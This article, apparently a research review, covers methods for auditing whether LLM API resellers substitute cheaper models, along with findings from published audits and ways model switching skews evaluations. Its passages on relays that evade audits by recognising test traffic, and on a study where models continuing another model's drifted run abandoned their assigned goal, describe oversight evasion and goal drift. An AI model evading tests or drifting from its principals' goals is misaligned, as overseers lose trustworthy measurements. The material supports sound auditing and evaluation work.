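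The lower that probability, the less typical the reply. In the main test, a reply counts as a "tell" if it is less typical than about 95% of the named model's own replies. An endpoint that always uses the named model therefore produces tells about 5% of the time, and a substitute model should produce them more often.

From these rates, IRIS calculates how many queries each kind of string would need to detect a chosen routing fraction. It picks the kind that needs the fewest and fixes the number of queries before contacting the suspect endpoint, so the auditor cannot keep querying until the result looks suspicious.

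When the question is whether the whole endpoint has been replaced, IRIS gives more queries to pairs of models that are harder to tell apart. It identifies these pairs with a pilot, using up to four queries at a time, that measures how quickly errors fall for each pair. In a test on six sizes of Qwen3, with about nine queries per pair on average, 87% of pairs reached the target accuracy, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number of queries.

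To estimate the fraction, IRIS turns the mixture formula around. If f is the observed share of tells, then

π̂ = (f − a)/(b − a)

where a and b are now the tell rates of the named model and the substitute. Suppose a is 5%, b is 65%, and 18 of 80 replies are tells, so f is 22.5%. The estimate is 17.5/60, or 29%. If the auditor has no idea what the substitute is, setting b to 100% gives a lower bound, here 18%.

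Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 models available through OpenRouter. They built the mixtures themselves from real replies and used 80 queries per audit:

| Requests that go to the substitute | Audits that detect it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

The average false-positive rate was 1.7%. These results are good for a method that reads only text, but they cover only the 218 of 272 possible pairs in which the substitute's tell rate was at least 15 percentage points above the named model's. Many of the other 54 pairs are close relatives, such as two sizes of Qwen3, and a seller might well choose a close relative. When 30% of requests went to the substitute, IRIS could detect it at least 95% of the time in only about half of all 272 pairs.

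IRIS's false-positive rate was also higher than average for some pairs. For one pair, it flagged the honest endpoint in 56% of audits. A stricter version of the test lowered the average false-positive rate to 0.65% and the power at 30% to 78%, but one pair still had a false-positive rate of 39%. When Fang and colleagues, who developed the rival method KBF, ran the published IRIS code, it wrongly flagged 4 of 16 honest endpoints.

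For substitutes whose replies IRIS already has on file, the estimated fraction was within about 4 percentage points of the truth, averaged over many simulated audits of each pair. A single audit is much less precise. In the example with 18 tells, the estimate is 29%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 44%.

A change of settings can also look like a second model. When Zhang and colleagues raised only a model's reasoning effort, from minimal to high, IRIS flagged the change in 61% of audits. It flagged a small change of temperature in only 8%. An auditor should check the reasoning token counts before accusing a service of substitution, since a router may have changed only the reasoning effort of the same model.

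### Looking for untypical replies to ordinary prompts

A request for 16 random bits is conspicuous. If the named model's weights are public, the auditor can use ordinary prompts instead, as Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, showed. Their method runs the named model over each reply and computes

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, the negative logarithm of the probability that the named model gives that token. Hₜ is the average surprise expected at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. A typical reply has a z near 0, and a z above 3 is unusual.

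An honest provider may use a different temperature from the auditor's, which raises or lowers how surprising all its replies are. The method first finds the temperature at which the batch's scores balance out around zero, then counts the replies that score above 3. If a second model writes only some of the replies, those still stand out after this adjustment. The endpoint fails if more replies score above 3 than the genuine model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 common configurations.

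With 200 requests, the method detected that 10% of requests were going to another model at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. MET and RUT, calibrated on the same range of honest configurations, never detected 10% routing in the main comparison.

When the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, wrote some of the longer replies, the method's power to detect it never rose above 7%, even with 25% of requests rerouted and a budget of 400. But in 79% to 99% of audits, the method flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. Mei and colleagues excluded such endpoints when they measured false alarms, so an auditor has to rule out such a wrapper before concluding that requests are being rerouted.

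### Comparing two rounds of factual questions

For closed models, Fang and colleagues adapted KBF, which asks obscure factual questions that the reference model answers consistently. Each request contains up to ten questions, and a single model answers them all, so the adapted test counts each request, rather than each question, as one piece of evidence.

The auditor has one set of answers from the reference and sends every request to the suspect twice. For each request, the test adds 1 for every round in which the suspect has more mismatches than the reference, and subtracts 1 for every round in which it has fewer. If the suspect always uses the reference model, the three sets of answers are interchangeable. The test therefore shuffles which of the three counts as the reference, and checks how often chance alone gives a total at least as high.

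If the reference has no mismatches on a request, and the suspect has four in one round and none in the other, the request scores +1. After shuffling, it would score +1 two thirds of the time and −2 one third of the time. If eight requests look like this and all the others are ties, the total is 8. This would happen by chance with probability (2/3)⁸, or 3.9%, so the endpoint fails at the 5% level.

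Fang and colleagues tried this on eight pairs of models and recorded the smallest routing fraction that the test caught 95% of the time:

| Substitute | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Budget model | 22–50% | 15–34% |
| Model of the same class | 34–75% | 22–55% |

These figures come from a simulated router choosing between stored answers, so a live service could give less clear results. The hardest substitution to detect was GLM-5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where detection was reliable only when more than half the requests went to GLM-5.

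Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, adapted KBF's idea to newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They chose questions that the official model answers correctly and several cheaper models get wrong, then mixed the official model's replies with substitutes' replies to find out when their test can detect a difference in accuracy. Such a difference doesn't identify which model replied, because changed instructions or settings, or cached replies, can also affect accuracy.

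KBF estimates the routing fraction with the same formula as IRIS, using mismatch rates in place of tell rates. Take Sonnet 4.6's measured rate of 1.3% and suppose that the substitute's rate is 45% and the endpoint's is 10%:

π̂ = (10 − 1.3)/(45 − 1.3) ≈ 20%

The estimated fraction depends heavily on which substitute the auditor assumes. If the substitute is a stronger model that mismatches on only 25% of the questions, the same observation means that 37% of requests went to it. If it is a weak model with a mismatch rate of 80%, the fraction is 11%. An auditor who cannot identify the substitute should report the range, here 11% to 37%, as Fang and colleagues do for their own candidates. This range is not a confidence interval, and it can exclude the true fraction if the real substitute isn't among the candidates.

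Chance adds more uncertainty. Sonnet's 224 questions fill at least 23 requests. If the true fraction is 20%, the share of 23 requests that reach the substitute has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a single round could easily give an estimate of 10% or 30%.

### When the route depends on the message

All these estimates describe the auditor's requests. They also apply to users' requests only if the service chooses the model at random. In Zhu and colleagues' version of the mixture, the routing fraction can depend on the prompt and on earlier exchanges, so each message x has its own fraction π(x). The fraction for the whole service is the average of π(x) over everything users send, whereas the auditor measures the average over the test questions.

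The fraction of requests routed to a second model can vary greatly depending on which requests are counted. If 2% of messages concern viruses and only those go to the second model, the fraction is 2% for the whole service, 100% for a student's question about a virus, and zero for an auditor who asks about boiling points. The auditor would not detect the second model, however many of these questions they sent.

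A dishonest relay can send only likely test questions to the genuine model, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. Zhang and colleagues studied how well disguising test requests helps them get past filters. A simple filter recognised all 13 plain requests for random strings and three of four reworded ones. When the researchers instead asked for the bits inside a line of a device log, a filter that looked for bare strings of bits in the output missed every reply, and eight replies were still enough to tell five commercial models apart. They consider a router that can identify the purpose of a request to be the main unsolved threat.

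If a router sends questions about a topic such as viruses to another model, a request for random digits won't reveal the switch, however well it is disguised, because it isn't about that topic. The auditor has to send messages that might trigger the switch, together with matched messages that differ only in the suspected trigger. The published rules for Claude and ChatGPT suggest starting with biology, cybersecurity and emotional distress.

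For example, every message could ask for eight random digits followed by a short explanation. Half the messages ask how an influenza virus enters a cell, and half ask how glucose does. The length, format, account and settings stay the same, each message starts a new conversation, and the order is random so that a busy hour doesn't affect only one topic. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the request for digits to a real task in this way, but they give no results for it.

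Six of ten virus messages might produce tells, compared with only one of ten glucose messages. If the topic made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 3% of the time. Twenty messages can be enough because the router may send nearly all messages on the right topic to the other model. The same router would be nearly impossible to detect in a random sample of traffic.

The auditor should also send the same pairs to the reference, since mentioning viruses might change how the named model picks its digits. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a local copy without a router. For a closed model, the developer's own endpoint may use the same safety classifier as the suspect service. Both would then switch models for the virus question, and the comparison would not reveal the switch. In that case, the auditor needs the developer's labels to know which model wrote the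 reference replies.

A classifier may stop the first model only after it has written the digits, so a second set of messages should ask for them at the end of the response.

Testing many topics makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tests 20 topics at the 5% level and the service is honest, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The auditor should therefore retest any topic that fails, using new message pairs, before drawing a conclusion.

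### Neutral questions after a trigger

Tests with single messages can miss changes that appear only in longer conversations, a limitation Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their own audit. To look for a sticky fallback, the auditor can open some conversations with the virus question and others with the glucose question, then ask for random digits in the second message of each. If the digits look like the second model's only after the virus question, the service kept using that model after the message that triggered the switch.

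It is better to ask for the digits only once per conversation, immediately after the trigger in some conversations and several turns later in others. Earlier strings in a conversation may influence later ones, and if the fallback model keeps answering after a trigger, ten requests after that one trigger are close to a single observation. Varying the delay also shows roughly when the named model returns.

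If a conversation stays on the second model, the service may have stored a record of the fallback, or its classifier may be flagging the old virus question again on every turn. Claude's API keeps its record of a fallback for about an hour, so an auditor could wait until it expires before continuing the conversation. If the second model still answers, the classifier is probably still flagging the old question. This test is mainly useful for services that don't label the model or whose labels the auditor doesn't trust, since the usage record on Anthropic's own API identifies the model.

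Sticky routing also affects estimates that involve no trigger. Zhang and colleagues simulated an endpoint that sent 30% of its requests to another model in runs averaging 16 requests. Eighty queries then contain only about five routing decisions, and the chance that all five go to the named model is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Power fell from 100% to 77%. The estimated fraction was still right on average, but the 95% interval contained the true value only 35% of the time. Auditors should spread their queries over many sessions and calculate the uncertainty from the number of sessions.

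### From a fraction to a single reply

An auditor who knows the exact routing fraction still cannot be sure which replies came from the other model. Suppose 20% of requests are routed there at random, and the tell rates are again 5% for the named model and 65% for the other. On average, 100 replies include 20 from the other model, 13 of them with a tell, and 80 from the named model, four of them with a tell. A reply with a tell therefore has a 76% probability (13/17) of coming from the other model, and a reply without one has an 8% probability (7/83).

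Mei and colleagues' thresholds allow an honest endpoint between five and eight untypical replies out of 200. An auditor who finds 20 can conclude that something is wrong with the endpoint, but this method also cannot tell them which of the 20 the named model wrote.

These calculations also apply only to replies to test questions. The reply to the student's virus question contains no random digits, and if the router considers the topic, 20% is the wrong starting point for it. To attribute that reply, the auditor needs the routing fraction for similar questions and evidence about the reply, such as a trustworthy label or its style.

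## What have audits of services on sale found?

Several groups have run these tests on commercial services, and each found endpoints that behaved differently from the advertised model. The number depended heavily on which services they tested and what they counted as a difference.

### Llama endpoints in 2024

Gao and colleagues ran the oldest of these audits in summer 2024. They applied MET, their test for comparing two sets of replies, to 31 endpoints at nine companies selling four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint passed if its replies were consistent with Meta's published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision.

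Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its replies also seemed to vary less than they should have, which could happen even with the right weights if a provider ignored the requested temperature.

Only two of the nine companies disclosed a practice that could change the output. Fireworks reused stored replies for similar requests, and Together quantized models. Together still passed every test, which is consistent with MET's weakness at detecting some quantized copies. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together.

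### Shadow APIs

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", their term for services that resell access to well-known models in regions the developer doesn't serve, and don't document where they send requests. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers, most of them peer-reviewed. Between September and December 2025 they tested the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on three popular services. LLMmap, the method with eight fixed questions, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one named.

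In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer. For example, one service's GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. A seller trying to save money would have little reason to make those swaps.

Some of the 11 may also be false alarms. In the researchers' controlled trial, LLMmap flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time, which would mean about one false alarm among 24 honest endpoints. But Fang and colleagues ran LLMmap on 16 honest endpoints and it flagged five. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight false alarms on average, with about a 10% chance of 11 or more. The two groups set up LLMmap differently, so neither rate necessarily applies to the audit.

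A second test makes it more likely that most of the differences are real. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also ran MET on each endpoint's answers to mathematics and science questions. MET detected a difference on both sets of questions for nine of the 11 endpoints that had failed LLMmap, but for only one of the 13 that had passed.

Even when a model passed LLMmap, it could perform differently than it did through the official service. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, yet its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google. The researchers suspect that the services used the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. On one kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, responses through Google scored 0.90 for harmfulness and those through the shadow services about 0.67. A safety tester who used a shadow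 service would have underestimated how easily this attack worked on Gemini.

### Relays selling Claude and GPT

Fang and colleagues used KBF, their test based on obscure facts, to check six models on eleven relay platforms. It flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, ten of them sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. It flagged no endpoint sold as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. Their main results cover six of the platforms, where KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, including six sold as Claude.

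The seven flags vary in strength. Two of the Opus endpoints were close to the threshold, with mismatches on 8.2% and 9.0% of questions, compared with 4.3% when the reference model was asked again. On another platform, the mismatch rate was 47.9% for Opus and 43.8% for Sonnet. Ordinary variation in Claude's answers is very unlikely to explain rates that high.

Seven platforms sold Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet at two prices each. KBF flagged the cheaper Opus on five platforms and the more expensive Opus on one. For Sonnet, the counts were two and one. If price made no difference and all 14 Opus offers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large, with the cheaper offers flagged more often, about 5% of the time. The Opus result suggests, but does not establish, that price mattered, and the Sonnet counts alone are very weak evidence. On average, the cheaper tiers disagreed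 with the reference on about 16% of questions and the more expensive ones on 5% to 8%.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between a shadow service's price and its loss of accuracy. They say this refutes the idea that more expensive services are more faithful, but their 24 endpoints are too few to support such a firm conclusion. Their comparison also mixed models and sellers, whereas Fang and colleagues compared two prices for the same model on the same platform.

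Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten relays with a method called GateScope. They asked each model 55 questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events, five times each. A classifier judged whether each of the 275 answers looked like the named model's. It recognized 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own endpoint as GPT-5's. For the nine relays that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%.

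The classifier relies on features such as answer length, the number of reasoning steps and whether the answer follows the required format. A hidden system prompt or lower reasoning effort could make genuine GPT-5 answers look unfamiliar, so the lowest figure does not mean that 87% of requests went to another model. Lin and colleagues conclude only that some relays "may" send requests to a different model.

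They also checked the relays' bills for GPT-4o. Eight of the ten charged what their published prices implied, one charged 7.6% more, and one charged 63% more. Overcharging is much easier to prove than substitution because the customer can see both the price and the bill.

### The same model from different providers

Other audits compare providers with each other. In July 2026, Bruckner used one-word answers to compare 34 pairs of providers on OpenRouter, where both providers in each pair offered the same model. In ten pairs, the two providers' answers differed more than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models.

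These ten pairs exceeded a threshold that about 95% of pairs of different models also exceed. The median distance between different models is 0.46, so Bruckner overstates the result by describing the ten pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do. One of the ten, GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI, had a distance of only 0.39. The largest distance, 0.72, was between Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of a small Llama model.

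The same census found that answers from Palmyra X5, which Writer marketed as its own flagship model, were only 0.141 away from those of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. That is less than the typical distance between two providers' answers from the same model (0.23) and about the same as the distance between two halves of one model's answers (0.14). This is good evidence that Palmyra X5 is Qwen3-235B or closely based on it, although one-word answers might not reveal further training that changed other abilities.

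Customers who ordered Palmyra X5 received Palmyra X5, so this would not be substitution. The issue is whether Writer disclosed the model's origin. It did so for the later Palmyra x6.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS, their test based on random digits and strings, to compare providers of the same open-weight model on OpenRouter. They found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs of providers. They attribute the differences to quantization and to kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and do not claim that any provider substituted another model.

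### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Audit | What was counted | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | Llama endpoints | 11 of 31 differed | Meta's weights |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, late 2025 | Shadow endpoints | 11 of 24 matched another model | Fingerprints of known models |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | Relay endpoints | 12 of 42 differed | A reference endpoint for each model |
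| Lin and colleagues, published April 2026 | Answers sold as GPT-5 | 13–97% recognized, depending on the relay | Fingerprints from official endpoints |
| Bruckner, July 2026 | Pairs of providers | 10 of 34 differed | Each other |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin, published July 2026 | Pairs of providers | 14 of 15 differed | Each other |

Leaving out GateScope, which counts answers, these results add up to 58 of 146, or 40%, but that figure is not useful because none of the samples was random. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues chose popular shadow services, for instance, and Bruckner could compare only the pairs of providers that OpenRouter's routing happened to supply. None of the studies weighted its results by how many customers each service has, so even an accurate rate would not show how many people receive the wrong model.

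A share of pairs is also different from a share of endpoints. Comparing each of six providers with every other gives 15 pairs. If five providers served identical copies and the sixth served something else, five of the 15 pairs would differ because of that one provider. A difference within a pair doesn't show which provider, if either, is faithful to the original.

The tests also differ in what they are meant to detect. KBF tolerates ordinary differences between deployments, including quantization, while IRIS is more sensitive to them. When Fang and colleagues ran both tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five ordinary routes, KBF accepted all five, while IRIS rejected the one through Amazon Bedrock. Two auditors using different tests could therefore report failure rates of 0% and 20% for the same five routes.

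### What a flag supports

Two of the three shadow services sold what they called a version of GPT-5, but LLMmap matched it to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. MET also found that both services' answers differed from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. Together, these results are good evidence that customers were not getting the outputs they would have got from OpenAI.

It is much less certain that GLM-4-9B wrote the answers. On competition mathematics problems, the services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model with 9 billion parameters should have done far worse. They suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the original on standard tests. As an example, they point out that the small Qwen2.5-7B came within 2 points of GPT-4o-mini on science questions. But Qwen scored only 3% on the mathematics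 problems, compared with 14% for GPT-4o-mini, so this example does not explain how a small model could nearly match GPT-5 on them.

LLMmap also returns the closest model in its collection, even if none is very close. The two services' answers were 20.9 and 23.5 away from GLM-4-9B's fingerprint, while all eight official endpoints were closer to their own fingerprints, at 11.8 to 20.0. The real source could be a model missing from the collection, a mixture of several models, or GPT-5 with different settings.

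In an earlier exploratory run, the two services produced $5.70 and $5.35 worth of tokens at OpenAI's prices, while OpenAI's own endpoint produced $14.84 worth. The difference would be consistent with a lower reasoning effort. But the third service produced only $7.77 worth, and its GPT-5 passed LLMmap, so lower token use does not fully explain the other two failures.

The flag also does not prove fraud, because a seller may buy access from another reseller and not know which model answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues define "deceptive model claims" as a mismatch between the advertised name and the fingerprint, whatever the seller intended. But most readers will take "deceptive" to mean that the seller lied, which output tests cannot establish.

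### Innocent explanations

Services that offer the same open-weight model routinely differ in other ways. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, list quantization, safety wrappers and limits on conversation length among the differences. Their data came from a platform that tracked 29 providers in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. An auditor who has flagged an endpoint can check for the likeliest innocent causes:

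| Possible cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Chance, or a change in the reference model | The endpoint fails again on new questions, while the reference passes on the same day |
| Different precision, chip or software | The difference is larger than any between genuine copies run in several such configurations |
| A hidden system prompt or other wrapper | The reference still gives different answers under the same wrapper |
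| Different temperature or reasoning effort | No available setting makes the reference reproduce the endpoint's answers and token counts |
| Shortened conversation history | The endpoint also fails on short, single questions |
| Stored replies | The endpoint also fails on new questions with caching off |
| An announced router, fallback or redirect | The provider's documents and labels show no switch, and the failures also occur on topics that would not trigger one |

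Some of these checks are hard to do on a closed model. An outside auditor cannot run Claude at several precisions, for example, and usually doesn't know what a relay's hidden prompt contains. They may only be able to show that a particular explanation is unlikely.

If an auditor ruled out every cause in the table, substitution would be the most likely explanation, but the auditor would still not know which model was used instead. To identify it, the auditor would need to show that the endpoint matches one candidate on new questions and does not match that candidate's close relatives. Evidence of intent would have to come from other sources, such as routing records, invoices from the seller's supplier or internal messages.

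### What providers have said

A provider's explanation can answer questions that an output test cannot, as Parasail's did, but auditors rarely get one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of the three model families and received what they call "partial acknowledgment". They did not contact the shadow services, because a warning might have changed how the endpoints behaved. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time they published, but they do not attribute the closures to the audit.

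Gao and colleagues did not share their results with any provider before publication. Bruckner did not notify providers in advance, but released the raw data so that providers could check the findings, and offered to include their clarifications in later versions. Fang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues withheld the platforms' names, which protects a wrongly flagged seller but prevents customers from asking about the result. Lin and colleagues read the relays' public documents, price pages and policies, and found no disclosure of the behavior they had measured.

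Some resellers now advertise on their price pages that their models have passed verification. A provider that recognizes test traffic can treat it differently from customers' requests, so these claims are weak evidence unless customers know who ran the test and how.

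## What can an evaluator conclude when several models may have answered?

Auditors check whether a service used the model it named, but evaluators usually want to know how that model behaves. An evaluator's conclusions about the model's behavior can be wrong even if the service is honest and announces every switch.

### A rate that describes neither model

Suppose an evaluator sends risky prompts to a service and counts the harmful replies. Model A misbehaves on 2% of such prompts and model B on 0.2%, and the service sends 90% of them to B. The measured rate is

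0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%

This is a correct estimate of how often the service misbehaves on these prompts, but it is about a fifth of A's rate and nearly twice B's. If the provider later changes its router to send only half the prompts to B, the rate rises to 1.1%. An evaluator who assumes there is one model would report that the model had become nearly three times as likely to misbehave, although neither model had changed.

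Sorting the replies by model helps, but it may not recover A's 2% misbehavior rate. A router that chooses models based on the content of prompts may send A only the mildest tenth of them, on which A might misbehave just 0.5% of the time. To learn A's rate on all the prompts, the evaluator has to send all of them to A.

A model's score can depend heavily on whether another model answers the questions it refuses. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* explains that Fable refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer them instead. Vals AI also published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Fable scored 93.18% with Opus's help and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Those scores ranked it second and 94th, respectively.

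If both scores come from the same run, Opus supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind that second place. Neither score measures Fable's own accuracy, because Fable never answered the refused questions. Its accuracy could be as low as 55.6% if it would have got all of those questions wrong, or at least 93.2% if it would have got them all right. The same choice moved the overall Vals Index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who saw only the overall score would be unlikely to suspect a problem.

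### Contradictions between two models

In a consistency test, an evaluator asks about the same thing at two points in a conversation and counts the contradictions. Suppose models A and B never contradict themselves but disagree with each other on 20% of questions. If the service sends a random 10% of turns to B, two turns come from different models 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The evaluator will find a contradiction in 3.6% of pairs and may conclude that the model is unreliable.

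A switch can also hide a real disagreement between models. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to its own earlier answer when it could see it, and that this bias largely disappeared when the model was told the answer came from another model. After a fallback, the history normally presents every earlier reply as the assistant's own. Model B may therefore stick to an answer from model A that it would not have given itself, and the evaluator will count this as consistency.

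### Explaining another model's words

Evaluators sometimes ask a model why it gave an earlier answer to test whether it describes its own reasoning honestly. If model A recommended a treatment and model B now explains the recommendation, B is interpreting text that another model wrote. B's explanation may be good, but it is not evidence of how A reached its answer, and if it is wrong, B has not lied about its own reasoning.

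Models may not notice when they are credited with a choice they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifteen models each chose the better of two responses and gave reasons. Wu then thanked them for choosing the other response and asked them to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. When the models first gave only a label, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every false claim.

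Wu concludes that some models detect the false claim only by comparing it with the text of their earlier answer. After a change of model, that comparison would mislead them, because the recommendation does appear in the assistant's earlier turns, even though a different model wrote it. Wu did not test this case. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that some models can detect, at above-chance rates, that someone has replaced an earlier turn, but an evaluator still shouldn't rely on the model to object.

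### When another model writes only the last turn

Even if the evaluator knows which model wrote a reply, the reply's quality can depend on which model wrote the earlier turns. To measure this, Khraishi and colleagues had model A write every turn but the last and model B write the last. They tested all 81 combinations of nine models, including the nine in which A and B were the same, on the same 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. They set the temperature to 0 and used low reasoning effort where the model allowed it.

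The effect of a switch is the average difference, over all conversations e, between B's score after A's turns and B's score after its own:

Δ(A→B) = E[score of A→B on e − score of B→B on e]

The first benchmark, CoQA, gives the model a passage and ten questions about it, many of which can't be understood without earlier ones. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between the last answer and a reference answer. The second, Multi-IF, uses three-turn conversations. Each turn adds requirements that a program can check, such as length or keywords, and a conversation succeeds only if it meets all the accumulated requirements.

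On CoQA, 16 of the 72 switches between different models changed the score significantly at the 5% level, and on Multi-IF 18 did. Chance alone would produce about four on each. The effects often differed by direction:

| Earlier turns → last turn | Benchmark | Effect in points | Effect of the reverse switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → GPT-5-nano | Multi-IF | +13.1 | −3.5 (not significant) |
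| GPT-5-nano → Claude Haiku 4.5 | Multi-IF | −7.6 | +9.6 |
| GPT-5-mini → Gemini 3 Flash | Multi-IF | −6.1 | −0.5 (not significant) |
| GPT-5-nano → DeepSeek V3.2 | CoQA | −4.5 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash → GPT-5-nano | CoQA | +4.2 | −2.1 |

Effects of this size can exceed the gap between two models in a product line. On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano alone succeeded in 33.3% of conversations and the larger GPT-5-mini in 43.4%. When GPT-5-nano finished conversations that Sonnet had started, it succeeded in 46.5%, the same as Sonnet alone. An evaluator who saw only that score could not have told that GPT-5-nano had finished the conversations.

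CoQA is the cleaner test because the passage stays in view and only the last answer is scored. A model could ignore the earlier answers and reread the passage, but the researchers suggest that some models instead treat those answers as settled, for instance about whom "she" refers to. DeepSeek V3.2 scored lower after turns from each of the eight other models than after its own, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher after all eight. However, each model's eight effects are measured against the same baseline, its score after its own turns. If DeepSeek happened to do unusually well on that baseline, all eight switches would look harmful.

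Khraishi and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to the effects:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α_A + β_B + ε

Here μ is the average effect, α_A is the influence of A's turns on whichever model follows, β_B is B's tendency to gain or lose when it takes over, and ε is what remains. When the researchers left out a pair of models and predicted its effect from the others, the formula explained 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. The shared baselines probably improve the fit a little. The α values correlated at about 0.6 across the two benchmarks, but the β values at only about 0.2, so a model that takes over well on one kind of task may do badly on another.

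### Conversations with several switches

The experiment had one switch, at the end, but real sessions can have many more. *MTRouter* (2026) describes a router that switched models about five times in successful episodes of ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science tasks. Adding up five values of Δ would not predict the result, because each Δ applies to a history produced by A alone, and after a second switch the history contains turns from both models. When a router chooses between two models on each turn, there are 1,024 possible sequences over ten turns, too many for an evaluator to test them all. If the session instead stays on the fallback model after switching to it, there are only 11, and an evaluator could test every one.

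The order of the models can matter more than how much each one writes. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had agents do series of related tasks, such as buying products that had to fit together. They switched between a small and a large Qwen model after about a quarter, half and three quarters of each series, passed on the full history at each switch, and scored every task after the first switch.

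The agents completed only 23.5% of the shopping tasks when the small model went first, even though the large model handled two of the three scored blocks. They completed 45.6% when the large model went first and handled one scored block. Starting with the stronger model also gave better results in six of the other seven combinations of models and tasks.

In experiments with a single swap between models, Choi and colleagues found that models tended to do better after a stronger model's history and worse after a weaker one's. Early mistakes partly explain this, since a wrong purchase stays in the basket. But the tendency remained when they compared runs with the same successes and failures before the swap. Models also picked up habits from the history, such as how detailed to make their search queries and how often to check their work.

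Coding agents show a similar effect when the switch happens mid-task. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) used 500 real software problems. On the tasks where a switch occurred, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 79.2% alone but only 69.2% after taking over from Haiku 4.5. Haiku solved 54.6% alone and 65.6% after taking over from Opus. Crediting each result to the model that finished the task would therefore underrate Opus by 10 percentage points and overrate Haiku by 11.

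The researchers then deleted the weaker model's messages but kept its changes to the code. Opus's success rate rose slightly, to 72.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate after taking over from the cheaper Luna rose from 67.5% to 79.7%, close to the 83.7% it achieved alone. For that pair, most of the loss came from Luna's messages rather than its code changes.

Not every earlier reply affects the final score. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, each time replacing one earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged". Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the final score. Some of these conversations would probably have improved on any second attempt, because the researchers had picked ones that went badly and tried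 replacing about six replies in each.

For safety evaluators, the most worrying case is a model that inherits a goal from another model's earlier responses. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told models to maximize a fund's profits in a simulated stock market and pressured them to buy low-emission stocks instead. The models from 2025 kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then had the newer models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

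All these runs started from one GPT-4o-mini transcript, and today's models may respond differently. But the experiment shows that the same model can pass a test of a disposition in its own conversation and fail it when continuing another model's. A score after a switch, good or bad, may therefore reflect the earlier model's behavior.

### Testing the service or testing the model

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* distinguishes a "practical" evaluation, which includes refusals and fallbacks, from a "pure" one, which tries to measure a single model. The argument for practical evaluation is that people use services, so a parent, a regulator or a company choosing a supplier needs to know what the service returns, whichever model writes it. A score for the model alone doesn't measure this when the public can only reach that model through its safeguards.

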